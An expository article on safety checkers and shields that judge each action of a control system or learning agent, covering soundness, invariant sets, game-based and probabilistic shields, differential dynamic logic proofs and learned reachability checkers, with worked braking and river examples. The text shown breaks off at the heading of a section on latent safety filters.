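# Safety checkers that judge each action in each state: who specifies them and how they can be verified

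## What a safety checker decides and what it must guarantee

A safety checker is a rule that takes the current state of a system and a proposed action and returns "safe" or "not safe" before the action takes effect. Researchers have built such rules for drones, self-driving cars, robot arms and power systems, often calling them "safety filters" or "shields", and operating systems use a similar rule to decide which files a program may open. Safety checkers matter more now that trained neural networks choose many of the actions. It is hard to prove things about a large network, but a checker only has to judge one action at a time, without explaining the network, and far smaller software may be able to do that.

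Most of the formal vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a numerical reward. This includes trying harmful actions. Designers can subtract reward for harm, and the agent will usually come to cause less of it, but *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) explains why this does not guarantee safety. The reward may leave out something that matters, and even a correct reward does not ensure good behaviour in conditions unlike those of training. The paper surveys methods with hard guarantees, which hold during training as well as in use, and all of these methods rely on a single function.

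### States, actions and verdicts

Imagine a car driving towards the edge of a cliff. Its *state* is the distance d to the edge, in metres, and the speed v, in metres per second. For other systems the state is whatever the checker takes into account at one moment about the system and its surroundings. An *action* is what the car does during the next second, such as holding its speed or braking with a certain force. The *policy* is the agent's own rule for choosing actions, here perhaps a trained network. Krasowski and colleagues write the checker as a function of a state s and an action a:

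φ(s, a) = 1 if a verification method has established that a is safe in s, and 0 otherwise.

The function is based on a *safety specification*, a statement of which states are unacceptable. For the car, the specification is that d must never fall below zero.

The word "safe" means different things for states, actions and verdicts. A *safe state* is one that satisfies the specification at that moment. Suppose the brakes slow the car by 8 m/s every second, so that it needs v²/16 metres to stop from speed v, or 25 metres from 20 m/s. A car 10 metres from the edge at 20 m/s is in a safe state because all four wheels are on the ground, although it will certainly go over. A *safe action* is one that leaves the system able to keep satisfying the specification. At 30 metres and 20 m/s, braking is a safe action and holding speed is not, because a second later the car would have 10 metres left and need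 25. An action is *verified safe* when φ returns 1 for it, which depends both on the car and on what the checker's designers were able to prove.

For any state s the three sets of actions nest inside one another:

verified safe actions ⊆ safe actions ⊆ all actions.

The inclusion on the left makes a checker *sound*, meaning that it never accepts an unsafe action. The two sets need not be equal, and where they differ the checker refuses harmless actions, which is called *over-refusal*. Suppose the designers allow for rain and assume braking of only 5 m/s², which makes the stopping distance at 20 m/s 40 metres instead of 25. On a dry road, 50 metres from the edge, the car could hold its speed for another second and still stop with 5 metres to spare. The checker refuses this action because it would leave only 30 metres, and the checker requires 40.

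Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a function that returns 0 for everything is sound. Schneider makes the same point about security rules in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), a paper on monitoring computer programs. Enforcing a stricter rule always enforces the looser rule it implies, but it also forbids harmless behaviour, and the strictest rule forbids all behaviour. A useful checker must therefore be sound and also accept most safe actions. Designers trade these two goals against each other whenever they choose how much rain to allow for.

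Soundness also depends on a model. The rain-proof checker accepts holding speed at 60 metres because 40 metres will remain, which is enough to stop in rain. On ice, with 3 m/s² of braking, the car would need 67 metres, so it would go over the edge even though the checker accepted the action. Krasowski and colleagues require the model to be *conformant*, meaning that it can be much simpler than the real system but must allow everything relevant to safety that the real system can do. They write that provably safe methods do not apply where no such model exists. They add that practitioners often weaken the specification to "legal" or "passive" safety, under which a collision that another road user makes inevitable does not count as a failure. The guarantee then covers only the car's own conduct, which is less than a passenger might expect.

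### Why a verdict on one step has to cover the future

Several research communities have independently named states like the doomed car's, in which failure has not happened yet but no action can prevent it. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a robotic vehicle travelling at 100 km/h two metres from a wall. For a point mass with unit braking, the stopping distance is v²/2, so the doomed region in front of an obstacle grows with the square of the speed. Roboticists call these states *inevitable collision states*, and the paper of that title extends the definition to moving obstacles. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) uses "irrecoverable" for a state that is not itself a violation but leads to one under every sequence of actions. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement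 Learning*, borrow from viability theory and call a state "viable" if some policy can keep the system out of failure from there. The term "safe state" can confuse readers because it excludes the doomed states in some of these papers and includes them in others.

A checker that tests only whether the next state satisfies the specification can accept an action that makes a later violation unavoidable. It must also test whether the next state is doomed, meaning that no sequence of actions from it avoids a violation. LaValle notes that for systems without drift, which can stay exactly where they are, the only doomed states are collisions, so the second test adds nothing. A system with momentum can be doomed before it collides, and in complicated surroundings the doomed states can be very hard to find. LaValle's example is a small aeroplane that flies into a cave of winding corridors. Every state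 inside the cave may be doomed, in which case so is every state outside from which the plane can no longer avoid entering.

The checker must look far enough ahead to detect irrecoverable states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* assumes that there is some number of steps within which any such state leads to a violation, whatever the agent does, so searching that many steps ahead is enough. The assumption holds for the car. If its top speed is 40 m/s and its brakes deliver 8 m/s², a car that can no longer stop in time reaches the edge within five seconds, even under full braking. When random disturbances have no upper bound, safety can't be guaranteed forever, so Eisele and colleagues require only that the system avoid failure for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ.

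For the car, a shortcut replaces the search. Write b for the braking strength and define the margin m = d − v²/2b, the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. During one second of full braking from a speed above b, the distance shrinks by v − b/2 and the speed by b. The stopping distance also shrinks by v − b/2, so m does not change. (At lower speeds the car stops within the second, m metres from the edge.) The states with m ≥ 0 therefore form an *invariant set*, which means that every state in it is safe and that from each one some action, here full braking, keeps the car in the set. The checker only has to compute m for the next state and accept the action if m is not negative, because the car can then be kept safe at every later step.

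Krasowski and colleagues prove the general result by induction. If a system starts in a verified state, meaning a safe state in which the checker accepts at least one action, then some sequence of accepted actions keeps it in safe states until the end of the episode. The proof relies on how acceptance is defined. The checker accepts action a in state s only if every state that could follow is also verified.

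- *Start.* The initial state is safe, and a verified action is available there.
- *Step.* Take any verified action. By the definition, whichever state follows is safe and again offers a verified action, so the system is back in the situation in which it started.
- *End.* The last state of the episode needs only to be safe, because nothing comes after it.

The argument proves slightly more than the proposition. The agent can pick any verified action at each step, without having to find one particular safe sequence, and it will never reach a safe state that has no verified action.

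This definition of acceptance is circular, since whether φ accepts an action now depends on what φ will accept later. Using an invariant set avoids the circularity, and so does carrying a complete plan. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes a filter that carries a plan and accepts an action when the next state is "recoverable". The designers fix a backup policy in advance, and the filter simulates it in the model for a set number of steps from that next state. The state is recoverable if the backup policy reaches a failure-free region that it then never leaves. This test is easy to run, but it causes its own over-refusal. If a car's only backup is to brake, the filter will refuse actions after which swerving would have saved the car.

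### What happens to a refused action

When the checker returns 0, the system needs a different action. Krasowski and colleagues sort the existing methods for providing one into replacement, projection and masking. The rain-proof checker illustrates how they differ. The car is 50 metres from the edge, moving at 20 m/s, and the policy proposes to hold speed.

Under *replacement*, the system carries out an action from the verified set instead of the refused one. It may pick this action at random or use a fixed *fallback action*, such as full braking. Only the fallback is feasible when there is no time to compute the whole verified set.

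*Projection* executes the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies φ(s, a) = 1. The system finds this action by solving a small optimisation problem. For the car, the answer is to brake at about 2.35 m/s², the gentlest braking the checker permits, which leaves a margin of zero. Projection needs a sensible measure of distance between actions, which exists for braking forces but perhaps not for a list of unrelated commands. As in this example, it also tends to place the system exactly on the boundary of what the checker permits, where an error in the model does the most damage.

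*Masking* acts before the choice. The policy receives only the verified actions, and its probabilities are rescaled to sum to one:

π′(a | s) = φ(s, a) · π(a | s) / (sum of π over all verified actions in s).

If the policy gives 60 per cent probability to holding speed, 30 per cent to braking at 3 m/s² and 10 per cent to full braking, masking out holding speed raises the two braking probabilities to 75 and 25 per cent. The agent never proposes an unsafe action, but the checker has to examine every action instead of one. If it can verify only a few, the agent has little left to learn from.

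The proposition applies to all three methods because each executes only verified actions. The methods differ in how well the agent learns and performs, which Krasowski and colleagues compared in a benchmark.

### Rules about histories

Many rules depend on past actions as well as the present one. In Schneider's standard example, a program must not send messages after it has read a file. A function of the present action alone cannot express this rule, because it restricts only the order of reading and sending. The state must therefore record the relevant part of the past. Schneider adds one variable that starts at 0 and changes to 1 when the program reads a file, and the checker refuses a "send" whenever the variable is 1. The rule then depends only on the current state and action, so φ(s, a) needs no change.

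Deadlines work in the same way. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless et al., 2026) adds a timer to the state that falls by one at every step, which turns "reach the worksite within 60 steps" into a condition on the enlarged state. In principle, the state could store the entire history. Schneider concedes that some rules would need unbounded memory, such as a rule that a variable must always equal the sum of its earlier values, but he argues that real security rules need only modest amounts.

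A checker cannot enforce some requirements, however much information the state contains. Computer scientists divide requirements on a single run into *safety properties*, which forbid something bad, and *liveness properties*, which demand that something good eventually happens. By definition, every violation of a safety property occurs at an identifiable point in the run, after which no continuation can repair it, so a checker can refuse the action that would reach that point. "The car eventually arrives" is a liveness property. However long the car has stood still, it could still arrive later, so there is never a particular action to refuse. Schneider proved that monitors which watch a program run and stop it before a violation can enforce only safety properties. In his commercial example, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken payment from doing anything other than delivering the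 service, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

So and colleagues show that a stronger checker has the same problem. It accepts an action as long as the whole task, including the goal, can still be completed afterwards. In their counterexample, there are two states, 0 and 1, each action selects the next state, and the task is to reach state 1 at some time. An agent that always chooses 0 passes every check, because state 1 is always one step away, but it never completes the task. Giving every goal a deadline restores the guarantee, because a missed deadline is a definite bad event. At the last moment when the goal is still within reach, the checker rejects further delay and its fallback takes over.

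What a checker can enforce depends partly on its fallback. Schneider's monitors respond to a violation by halting the program, which he notes cannot enforce a deadline in seconds, because time keeps passing after the program halts. A fallback that can finish the task could still meet the deadline. Schneider's theory also has no counterpart to the doomed car, because it assumes that the monitor can stop the program at any moment. The monitor therefore always has a safe action available, whereas a car moving at 20 m/s may not, since it cannot stop instantly.

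The other requirements a checker cannot enforce are those that compare runs. A program leaks a secret if its output would have been different had the secret been different. Similarly, a lending program may be required to give an applicant the same answer it would have given had the applicant been of another sex. Even a complete record of one run cannot show whether either requirement is met, because it contains only one of the two cases. Schneider notes that designers can instead enforce a stricter rule that implies the one they want. The ban on sending after reading is such a rule. It prevents leaks from files by blocking all later messages, most of which may be harmless, so the specification causes over-refusal even if the checker enforces it perfectly.

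### The reference monitor

A correct φ protects nothing if actions can reach the world without passing through it. Computer security dealt with this problem half a century ago. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and had to assume that some of them would write hostile programs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out the concept of a *reference monitor*, which compares every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs with a list of what its user may do. The report makes three demands on any mechanism that implements the concept:

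- It must be tamper-proof, since otherwise a hostile program could alter it and the protection would be void.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs may bypass it, they become part of the security mechanism themselves and have to meet the same demands.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, because without this there is no ground for believing that it works in every case.

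Anderson applied these demands to GCOS III, an operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system ran with that check switched off, even when working on a user's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not have met the demands either, because with its supporting software it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely. Testing by attack could not replace that analysis. Teams that the government set to break into such systems had succeeded every time, and Anderson observed that even a failed attack would have left the security of the system unknown.

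All three demands carry over to a checker for a learning agent. Always invoked means that every route from the policy to the motors, or to the network connection, runs through φ. Schneider warns that ensuring this can take a lot of work, because a rule about "send" holds only if whoever writes it has found every way the program can send a message, including those buried deep in the system. Tamper-proof means that the agent cannot write to the checker's code or to its stored history, such as the variable that records a file read. The demand for smallness is the best argument for a separate checker, since the policy may have billions of parameters while the stopping-distance rule fits on one line. The *trusted base*, meaning everything that must be correct for the proof to hold in practice, includes the code of φ, the sensors that report d and v, the figure for the brakes and the specification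 itself. Anderson similarly left the identification of users, physical security and the correct working of the hardware outside the concept.

The definition of φ does not specify where those other parts come from. Someone has to decide which states are unacceptable and vouch for the model that predicts what an action will lead to, and there has to be agreement on exactly what is to be proved. In one approach, engineers do all of this by writing down the forbidden states and the equations of motion and proving that the system stays within an invariant set. In another, people label examples of failure and train a network to generalise from them, so the data replace the written specification. For software agents, the deploying organisation can write the rules, and a proof may then cover only whether the mechanism enforces them as written. In the most ambitious proposal, the public sets the limits,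 and a proof must show, against a model of the relevant part of the world, that the system's actions will respect them.

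## Engineers write the checker and prove it from a model of the dynamics

*Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes an approach in which engineers write both the specification and the model, and the checker follows from their proof. The engineers have to understand brakes or water valves, but they don't need to know anything about the network that will choose the actions.

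This independence is the best reason to work this way. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) tested it on a simulated robot that navigates by lidar, which measures distances with laser light. When they cut off a fully trained policy's access to the lidar, the robot hit an obstacle in 78 per cent of runs. When they added a shield that could still read the lidar, the robot hit nothing, but it failed to reach its target in most runs.

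*Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, 2024) points out that proving a self-driving car's policy safe would mean examining every possible traffic situation, and doing so again after each update of the policy. A proof about the checker has to cover much less, because avoiding a hazard is usually simpler than doing the whole task. For example, a proof that the car will not hit a wall needs only the car's motion and the wall's position. It can ignore how a good driver would weigh speed against comfort and the passenger's habits.

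### Shields as games

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, derive the checker from a game between two players. The environment picks what happens, from everything that the engineers' model permits, and the system picks actions. The system wins if it never enters an unacceptable state. Engineers assume that the environment plays as badly for them as the model permits, and they look for the states from which the system can still win. A simple procedure finds these states:

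1. Start with all states that satisfy the specification.
2. Delete every state in which each available action has at least one possible outcome outside the remaining set.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round deletes nothing.

Imagine a motorboat on a river above a weir. Engineers divide the river into four stretches, numbered downstream, and call the weir state 5. Once a minute the boat steers either downstream or upstream. Stretch 1 is slack water, but lower down a surge may carry the boat along, by one stretch from stretch 2 and by two from stretches 3 and 4. The model therefore lists these outcomes:

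| Stretch | Steer downstream | Steer upstream |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 or 4 | 1 or 2 |
| 3 | 4 or 5 | 2 or 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 or 5 |

The set starts as {1, 2, 3, 4}. The first round deletes stretch 4, where either action can end at the weir. Stretch 3 stays in the set for now, because steering upstream from it leads to 2 or 4, and both were in the set when the round began. The second round deletes stretch 3, because 4 is no longer in the set. The third round deletes nothing, since a boat in stretch 2 can steer upstream and stay within {1, 2}. The remaining set, {1, 2}, is the *winning region*, the largest invariant set that the model allows.

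The checker accepts an action only if all its outcomes lie in the winning region. It accepts both actions in stretch 1 but only steering upstream in stretch 2. Steering downstream from stretch 2 leads to water from which nobody can guarantee a return, although it cannot take the boat over the weir within that minute.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield is sound and that it interferes as little as possible. It refuses an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, the action would create a risk that no later choice could remove. No sound checker built on the same model could accept more actions, so if the shield refuses harmless ones, the engineers have to improve the model rather than the algorithm.

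Their water tank example shows how much of the rule the engineers can leave to the algorithm. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and an open valve lets in between 1 and 2. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The engineers write these requirements in *temporal logic*, which adds expressions such as "always" and "at the next step" to ordinary logic. Software combines them with the model of the tank into a game with 602 states and solves it in less than a second. The resulting shield blocks any attempt to open the valve when the level is above 93 litres. The software derived this limit, which is not in the specification. An opened valve may add 6 litres before it can close again, which would fill the tank if it already held 94.

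### Probabilistic shields

The boat's checker treats a surge that comes once a century like one that comes every few minutes. Engineers who know how likely each outcome is can build a *probabilistic shield* instead. For each action, they calculate the lowest probability of failure the system could achieve after taking it, and the shield blocks the action if this probability exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a surge occurs in 1 per cent of minutes. A boat that steers upstream from stretch 4 then has about a 1 per cent chance of going over the weir. From stretch 3 the chance is about 0.01 per cent, because it would take two surges in a row. Steering downstream from stretch 2 carries a risk of about 0.02 per cent, provided the boat turns back immediately afterwards. With a threshold of 0.1 per cent, the shield allows this action, which the worst-case shield blocked. A surge may still carry the boat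 from there into stretch 4, where neither action meets the threshold, so the engineers also have to specify a fallback for stretch 4, where steering upstream is the less dangerous action.

The threshold applies to each action separately, so a boat that goes down from stretch 2 and back up 5,000 times passes the check on every trip, yet it has about a 63 per cent chance of going over the weir at some point. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) limits the total risk with a *violation budget*, a number stored with the state that records how much probability of failure the policy may still use. Each action has to fit within the remaining budget. A total budget of 0.1 per cent would cover only four of the boat's round trips.

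Engineers must also find the probabilities in the model, such as the 1 per cent chance of a surge, and they usually estimate them from data. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues replace each estimate with an interval that very probably contains the true value, and design the shield for the worst values in the intervals. They tested this in a media-streaming problem and two kinds of maze game. When data were scarce, shields built on plain estimates often missed the required level of safety, although the agents earned high rewards. Shields built on intervals reached that level, but their agents earned lower rewards. With too few samples, however, the intervals were so wide that no shield could meet the requirement.

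### Whether a shield exists

The worst-case procedure can also leave no safe states. If surges could sweep a boat out of stretch 1 as well, the procedure might delete all four stretches, and no checker could guarantee the boat's safety under that model. Logicians call a specification *realizable* if the system has an acceptable response to everything the environment can do. Engineers can test for this before deployment to find out whether they must change the machine, the model or the requirements.

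The test matters most when several rules apply at once, since each may be easy to satisfy alone. Kim and colleagues gave their robot rules against movements that would cause a collision and rules against repeating a recent action in the same place, so that it would not circle forever. In a tight corner, the only movement that avoids a collision may be one the robot has just made. How often this happens depends on how far back the second kind of rule applies and how coarsely it groups similar actions.

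The robot ran out of permitted actions in 336 of 500 test episodes with a long memory and coarse groups, and in none of 500 with the same memory and finer groups. But the formal test showed that the finer version was not realizable either, because there were states, never reached in those episodes, in which every action broke some rule.

This robot's positions and distances are real numbers, so it has infinitely many states, and they can't be deleted one by one. Kim and colleagues used a form of temporal logic that includes real numbers. In general, a computer may search forever without settling whether a specification in this logic is realizable. Kim and colleagues proved that the search always ends if the current state and action determine every future value that the rules mention. Their proof covers a robot with predictable motion among obstacles, but not every machine.

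### Proofs about continuous motion

Engineers can also reason directly about the equations of motion. *Differential dynamic logic*, which the computer scientist André Platzer developed, is a language for such proofs. Its usual safety statement has the form

init → [{ctrl; plant}*] safe

- *ctrl* describes what the controller may do. It usually leaves a choice open, for instance "pick any acceleration that passes this test".
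- *plant* contains the physics, as differential equations that run until the controller acts again.
- The star means that the two take turns any number of times.
- The square brackets mean "after every possible run of".

In words, if the system starts in a state that satisfies *init*, then *safe* holds however long the system runs, whichever permitted actions the controller picks. Because the model allows the physics to stop at any instant, the statement also covers the moments between decisions, which a check at fixed time steps would miss.

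Nobody can examine infinitely many runs, so the proof uses a *loop invariant*, a condition J that describes an invariant set as a formula. The engineer proves that *init* implies J, that one turn of controller and physics starting in J also ends in J, and that J implies *safe*. A program called KeYmaera X checks every step of the proof and can find many of the steps itself. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012) reports that researchers had used its predecessor, KeYmaera, to verify controllers for motorway lanes, road junctions, lifts and surgical robots.

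One such proof covers a whole family of controllers. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) uses the term *control envelope* for a description of permitted behaviour that leaves open which permitted action to take. In its example, full braking is always allowed, and other accelerations are allowed if they pass a test. Always braking would be safe but useless, and a network can learn which permitted actions also serve other goals.

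### The braking rule

*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020), which is mainly about checkers for camera images, gives a small example of such a test. A vehicle at distance d from a fixed obstacle approaches it at speed v. The controller chooses an acceleration a, which is negative for braking, and may not be able to act again for T seconds. Full braking decelerates the vehicle at rate B. The margin ε allows for errors in measuring the distance.

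The rule follows from the distance the vehicle needs to stop, since it may have to keep the chosen acceleration for the full T seconds before braking as hard as it can.

1. During the T seconds it travels vT + aT²/2 and reaches the speed v + aT.
2. Braking from that speed takes a further (v + aT)²/2B.
3. The sum of the two distances must be less than d − ε.

Multiplying by 2B and collecting terms gives

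2B(d − ε) > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv).

If v = 10 m/s, B = 5 m/s², T = 0.5 s and ε = 1 m, a vehicle that accelerates at 2 m/s² covers 5.25 metres in the half-second and reaches 11 m/s, from which it needs another 12.1 metres to stop. With the 1-metre margin, the checker accepts this action only if the obstacle is more than 18.35 metres away. The obstacle must be more than 16 metres away for coasting and more than 11 for full braking. At 17 metres, the checker would therefore accept coasting or accelerating at up to about 0.87 m/s², but not at 2 m/s².

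For full braking, a equals −B, so the last term vanishes and the rule reduces to 2B(d − ε) > v². This condition is the loop invariant. It describes the same invariant set as for the car at the cliff, with the margin ε added, so full braking always remains available.

The derivation assumes that the vehicle is still moving after T seconds. Hunt and colleagues state the rule without this condition, so it is slightly too lenient for gentle braking at low speed. At 1 m/s, braking at 4 m/s² stops the vehicle after 12.5 centimetres, but the rule requires only 10 centimetres beyond the margin. An error of this size is easy to make and would rarely show up in tests. A prover can't complete a proof of the rule without the missing condition, which is a good reason to check even elementary physics by machine.

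A stronger fallback also means the checker has to refuse fewer actions. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) describes a car with two controllers. The ordinary controller stays within limits that are comfortable for passengers. The safety controller may brake at full force, so it can wait longer before taking over.

### Controller monitors and model monitors

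The ModelPlex method turns a proved statement of this kind into two tests that a computer can run while the system operates. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) uses both tests to supervise a learning agent.

The *controller monitor* CM(s, a) is the safety checker φ. It returns "true" if the proof covers action a in state s, and for the vehicle it amounts to the braking inequality. The *model monitor* MM(s, a, s′) runs one step later and checks whether the equations allow action a in state s to lead to the state s′ that the sensors now measure. Suppose the vehicle brakes fully from 10 m/s and the model predicts 7.5 m/s after half a second. If the road is icy and the brakes deliver only 3 m/s², the sensors measure 8.5 m/s and the model monitor returns "false".

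While the model monitor returns "true", the agent may choose only actions that the controller monitor accepts. Fulton and Platzer prove that, if the model is accurate, this restriction keeps the agent in safe states both during and after training. They tested the method on a simulated cruise control that follows another car. After 100,000 training steps, an unprotected agent crashed from 10,492 of 12,848 starting states. The protected agent never crashed, although from most starting states it braked so much that it lost the car in front.

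Fulton and Platzer's method lifts all restrictions once the model monitor returns "false". They reason that a model that has just failed is no basis for forbidding actions, and that the agent may learn to recover. In a second experiment, they randomly shortened the gap between the cars in 5 per cent of steps. The protected agent crashed from fewer than ten starting states, compared with more than 10,000 for the unprotected one. This is encouraging, but the disturbances were small and the task was simple. The theorem does not guarantee safety after the model first fails.

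### A proof for a neural network on a motorway

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies the whole procedure to a neural network that drives on a motorway. The car in front may now brake at any moment, as hard as a car can. The rule compares where the two cars would stop. If both drive at 20 m/s, and the front car can brake at 8 m/s² while the rear car can rely on only 5 m/s², the front car needs 25 metres to stop and the rear car needs 40. The rear car must therefore keep a gap of at least 15 metres, plus a margin for its reaction time.

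The rule has three cases. If the network chooses to brake harder than the guaranteed minimum, the checker assumes only the minimum, because the brakes may not keep up the extra force. If the car brakes more gently but will stop before the next decision, the checker uses the braking the network has chosen. The simpler rule gets this case wrong. Otherwise, the checker assumes the car will carry on for T seconds and then brake with the guaranteed force. KeYmaera X checked the main theorems, for a car in front and for a car behind, in about 15 seconds each. The theorems hold for any trip length and all permitted values of speed, braking force and reaction time.

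The network had learned in a simulator where cars ahead rarely brake hard. Prebet and colleagues started 1,000 runs from states where the car could still avoid a crash, and had the car in front make an emergency stop. Without the checker, the network crashed in 996 runs. With it, the network never crashed, whether the checker replaced refused actions with braking or let the network choose among accepted actions.

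They then tried to do without a checker by training a second network on frequent emergency stops. It passed 1,000 test runs without a crash. But a verification tool searched for inputs on which this network broke the rule, and found situations that led to 4,852 crashes in the simulator's ordinary traffic. A few were artefacts of the simulator's coarse time steps, and the network caused the rest. This is strong evidence for guarding a network with a proved checker instead of relying on good test results.

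### Who the authors are in practice

In these examples, control engineers and computer scientists write the specification. Standards bodies influence them indirectly. Fulton and Platzer cite ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, and DO-178C, which covers aircraft software, as examples of industry practice that requires evidence of safety. Such requirements give developers a reason to want a proof, but someone still has to write the formula.

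The effort grows with the number of settings. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to cover many at once. The researchers wrote 42 safety properties by hand for 31 Atari games. Some were general, such as "don't lose lives", and others applied to one game, such as keeping a bird away from cars. For each property, they wrote a small program that labels a moment of play as safe or unsafe. They tested six agents trained with leading methods of the time. All six violated 24 of the properties, including some that need no foresight, such as staying within bounds.

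Giacobbe and colleagues had no equations for the games' dynamics, so they built a shield that simulates every combination of moves for a limited number of steps and blocks those that lead to a violation. With the shield, all the agents satisfied the simple properties. The shield can't guarantee safety beyond those steps, and the 42 properties cover only the 31 games, so a new game would need its own properties.

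For cars and ships, part of the specification already exists as law. Alshiekh and colleagues list staying in the correct lane, stopping at red lights and obeying the speed limit as rules that engineers can express in temporal logic. "Always, if the light is red, the car does not enter the junction" is nearly a formula. Krasowski's dissertation includes formal versions of the traffic rules for ships, and agents that provably comply with them on the open sea. But legislators wrote these rules for people and left much to judgement. The international rules for preventing collisions at sea require a ship that must give way to take "early and substantial action", and whoever formalises this has to decide how many minutes count as early.

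Krasowski describes two difficulties in writing such specifications. Safety on the road includes following many traffic rules as well as avoiding collisions. Even "never collide" needs careful wording, because a crude version may leave standing still as the only verifiably safe action for a car at a city junction.

Taken literally, "never collide" may not be realizable, because another driver can hit a parked car. In a game in which other drivers may do anything, the deletion procedure would remove every state. Engineers can either assume limits on what other drivers do, as Prebet and colleagues do when they assume that no car reverses, speeds or leaves its lane, or weaken the goal to "no collision for which this car is at fault". This second option is why the "legal" and "passive" versions of safety are so common. Under the weaker goal, a stationary car is usually in an acceptable state,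 and a shield can exist. Engineers must then define fault, which brings traffic law into the specification as well as physics.

### What the model has to cover

All these proofs depend on a conformant model, and their guarantees don't cover behavior that the model leaves out. In the game of Alshiekh and colleagues, the system automatically wins if the environment does something that the model rules out. This is a reasonable way to set up the mathematics, since nobody can plan for behavior outside the model, but it means that the shield offers no protection in such cases.

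A small omission from the table can change which states count as safe. Suppose a surge in stretch 2 of the river can carry the boat two stretches instead of one. Steering upstream from there could then end in stretch 3, so the procedure would delete stretch 2 as well, leaving only the slack water. A checker based on the original table would keep letting the boat enter stretch 2, and its safety proof would still be valid for that table.

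Measurements help, but they can't prove that an outcome is impossible. As Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note, an event may have a small probability even if it never occurs in any number of samples. Their method can exclude such an event only if engineers assume a minimum probability for every possible event. Engineers can instead keep the outcome in the model, but the checker will then refuse more safe actions.

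The model must also match the machine in what each command does. The organisers of the motorway task had published a written specification and a simulator, and Prebet and colleagues found that the two differed. In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car. In the simulator, it lowered the target speed by one notch, so a car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 would speed up to 15 when told to brake. The proof did not cover such a car, and Prebet and colleagues had to train new networks whose commands matched the specification. Even then, the simulator departed from the equations so often that the full model monitor would have switched the shield off in most states. They replaced the monitor with a simpler test of whether the car was still inside the invariant set.

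Engineers can find and repair mismatches like these when the hazard depends on a few measurable quantities, such as speed, distance and water level. They have no comparable equations for whether a bag will spill when a robot lifts it, so researchers train checkers for such hazards on labelled examples of failure instead.

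## The checker is learned from labelled failures

A braking rule works because sensors can measure the distance to a wall. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) lists robot-arm hazards that have no such measurement: spilling a liquid, making a stack unstable, knocking one object over with another, or putting something heavy on a fragile surface. People recognise these failures on sight, even if nobody could write a formula for them. Supporters of learned checkers therefore want people to label recordings as failures or successes and a neural network to learn the rule from the labels.

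A label on a picture of a toppled vase marks a failure that has already happened, but the checker has to reject the push that would topple it. Researchers therefore train two functions. They train the first, h, on the labels to distinguish failures from other states. They derive the second, V, from h and a model of what each action does, and use it to identify the states from which failure is unavoidable.

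### From labelled failures to doomed states

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, a method from control theory, defines V. It starts from a margin h(s), which is negative in failure states and positive elsewhere. V(s) is the lowest margin the system will have from s onwards, provided that it always takes the best available action. A negative V(s) therefore means that the system will fail whatever it does. If f(s, a) is the state that follows action a in state s, then

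V(s) = min{h(s), max over a of V(f(s, a))}.

In words, the lowest margin from s onwards is the smaller of the present margin and the lowest future margin. The maximum is there because the system can choose its action.

Imagine an arm near a vase, with three possible states. In "far" the margin is 2, and the arm can wait or move to "near". In "near" the margin is 1, since nothing has fallen yet, but every action from there topples the vase. In "failure" the margin is −1 for good. Then

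V(near) = min{1, −1} = −1,

so "near" is doomed although its own margin is positive. To judge an action, the checker uses Q(s, a) = min{h(s), V(f(s, a))}, the lowest margin if the system takes a now and acts as well as possible afterwards. It accepts the action if Q is at least ε, a small positive number that allows for errors in learning. Waiting in "far" has a Q of 2. Moving to "near" has a Q of −1, so the checker refuses it.

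For the car at the cliff, with the distance d as its margin, V comes out as d − v²/2b, the distance left after an emergency stop. Engineers can derive that formula from physics. For a vase on a cluttered table they can't, so researchers train a network to approximate Q by reinforcement learning. The network sees many transitions from a state s to a next state s′, and each time training moves its output towards

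(1 − γ)h(s) + γ min{h(s), max over a of Q(s′, a)},

where γ is a number slightly below 1. Without γ the equation can have several solutions. In the example, waiting in "far" leads back to "far", so any V(far) between −1 and 2 would satisfy it, although the correct value is 2. With γ there is only one solution, but it is short-sighted. If the margin is 1 until the vase falls and −1 afterwards, a doomed state n steps before the fall gets the value 1 − 2γⁿ. With γ = 0.99 this is negative only for the last 68 steps, or 3.4 seconds for a robot that acts 20 times a second. A checker trained in this way can miss a failure that became unavoidable earlier.

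### Latent safety filters

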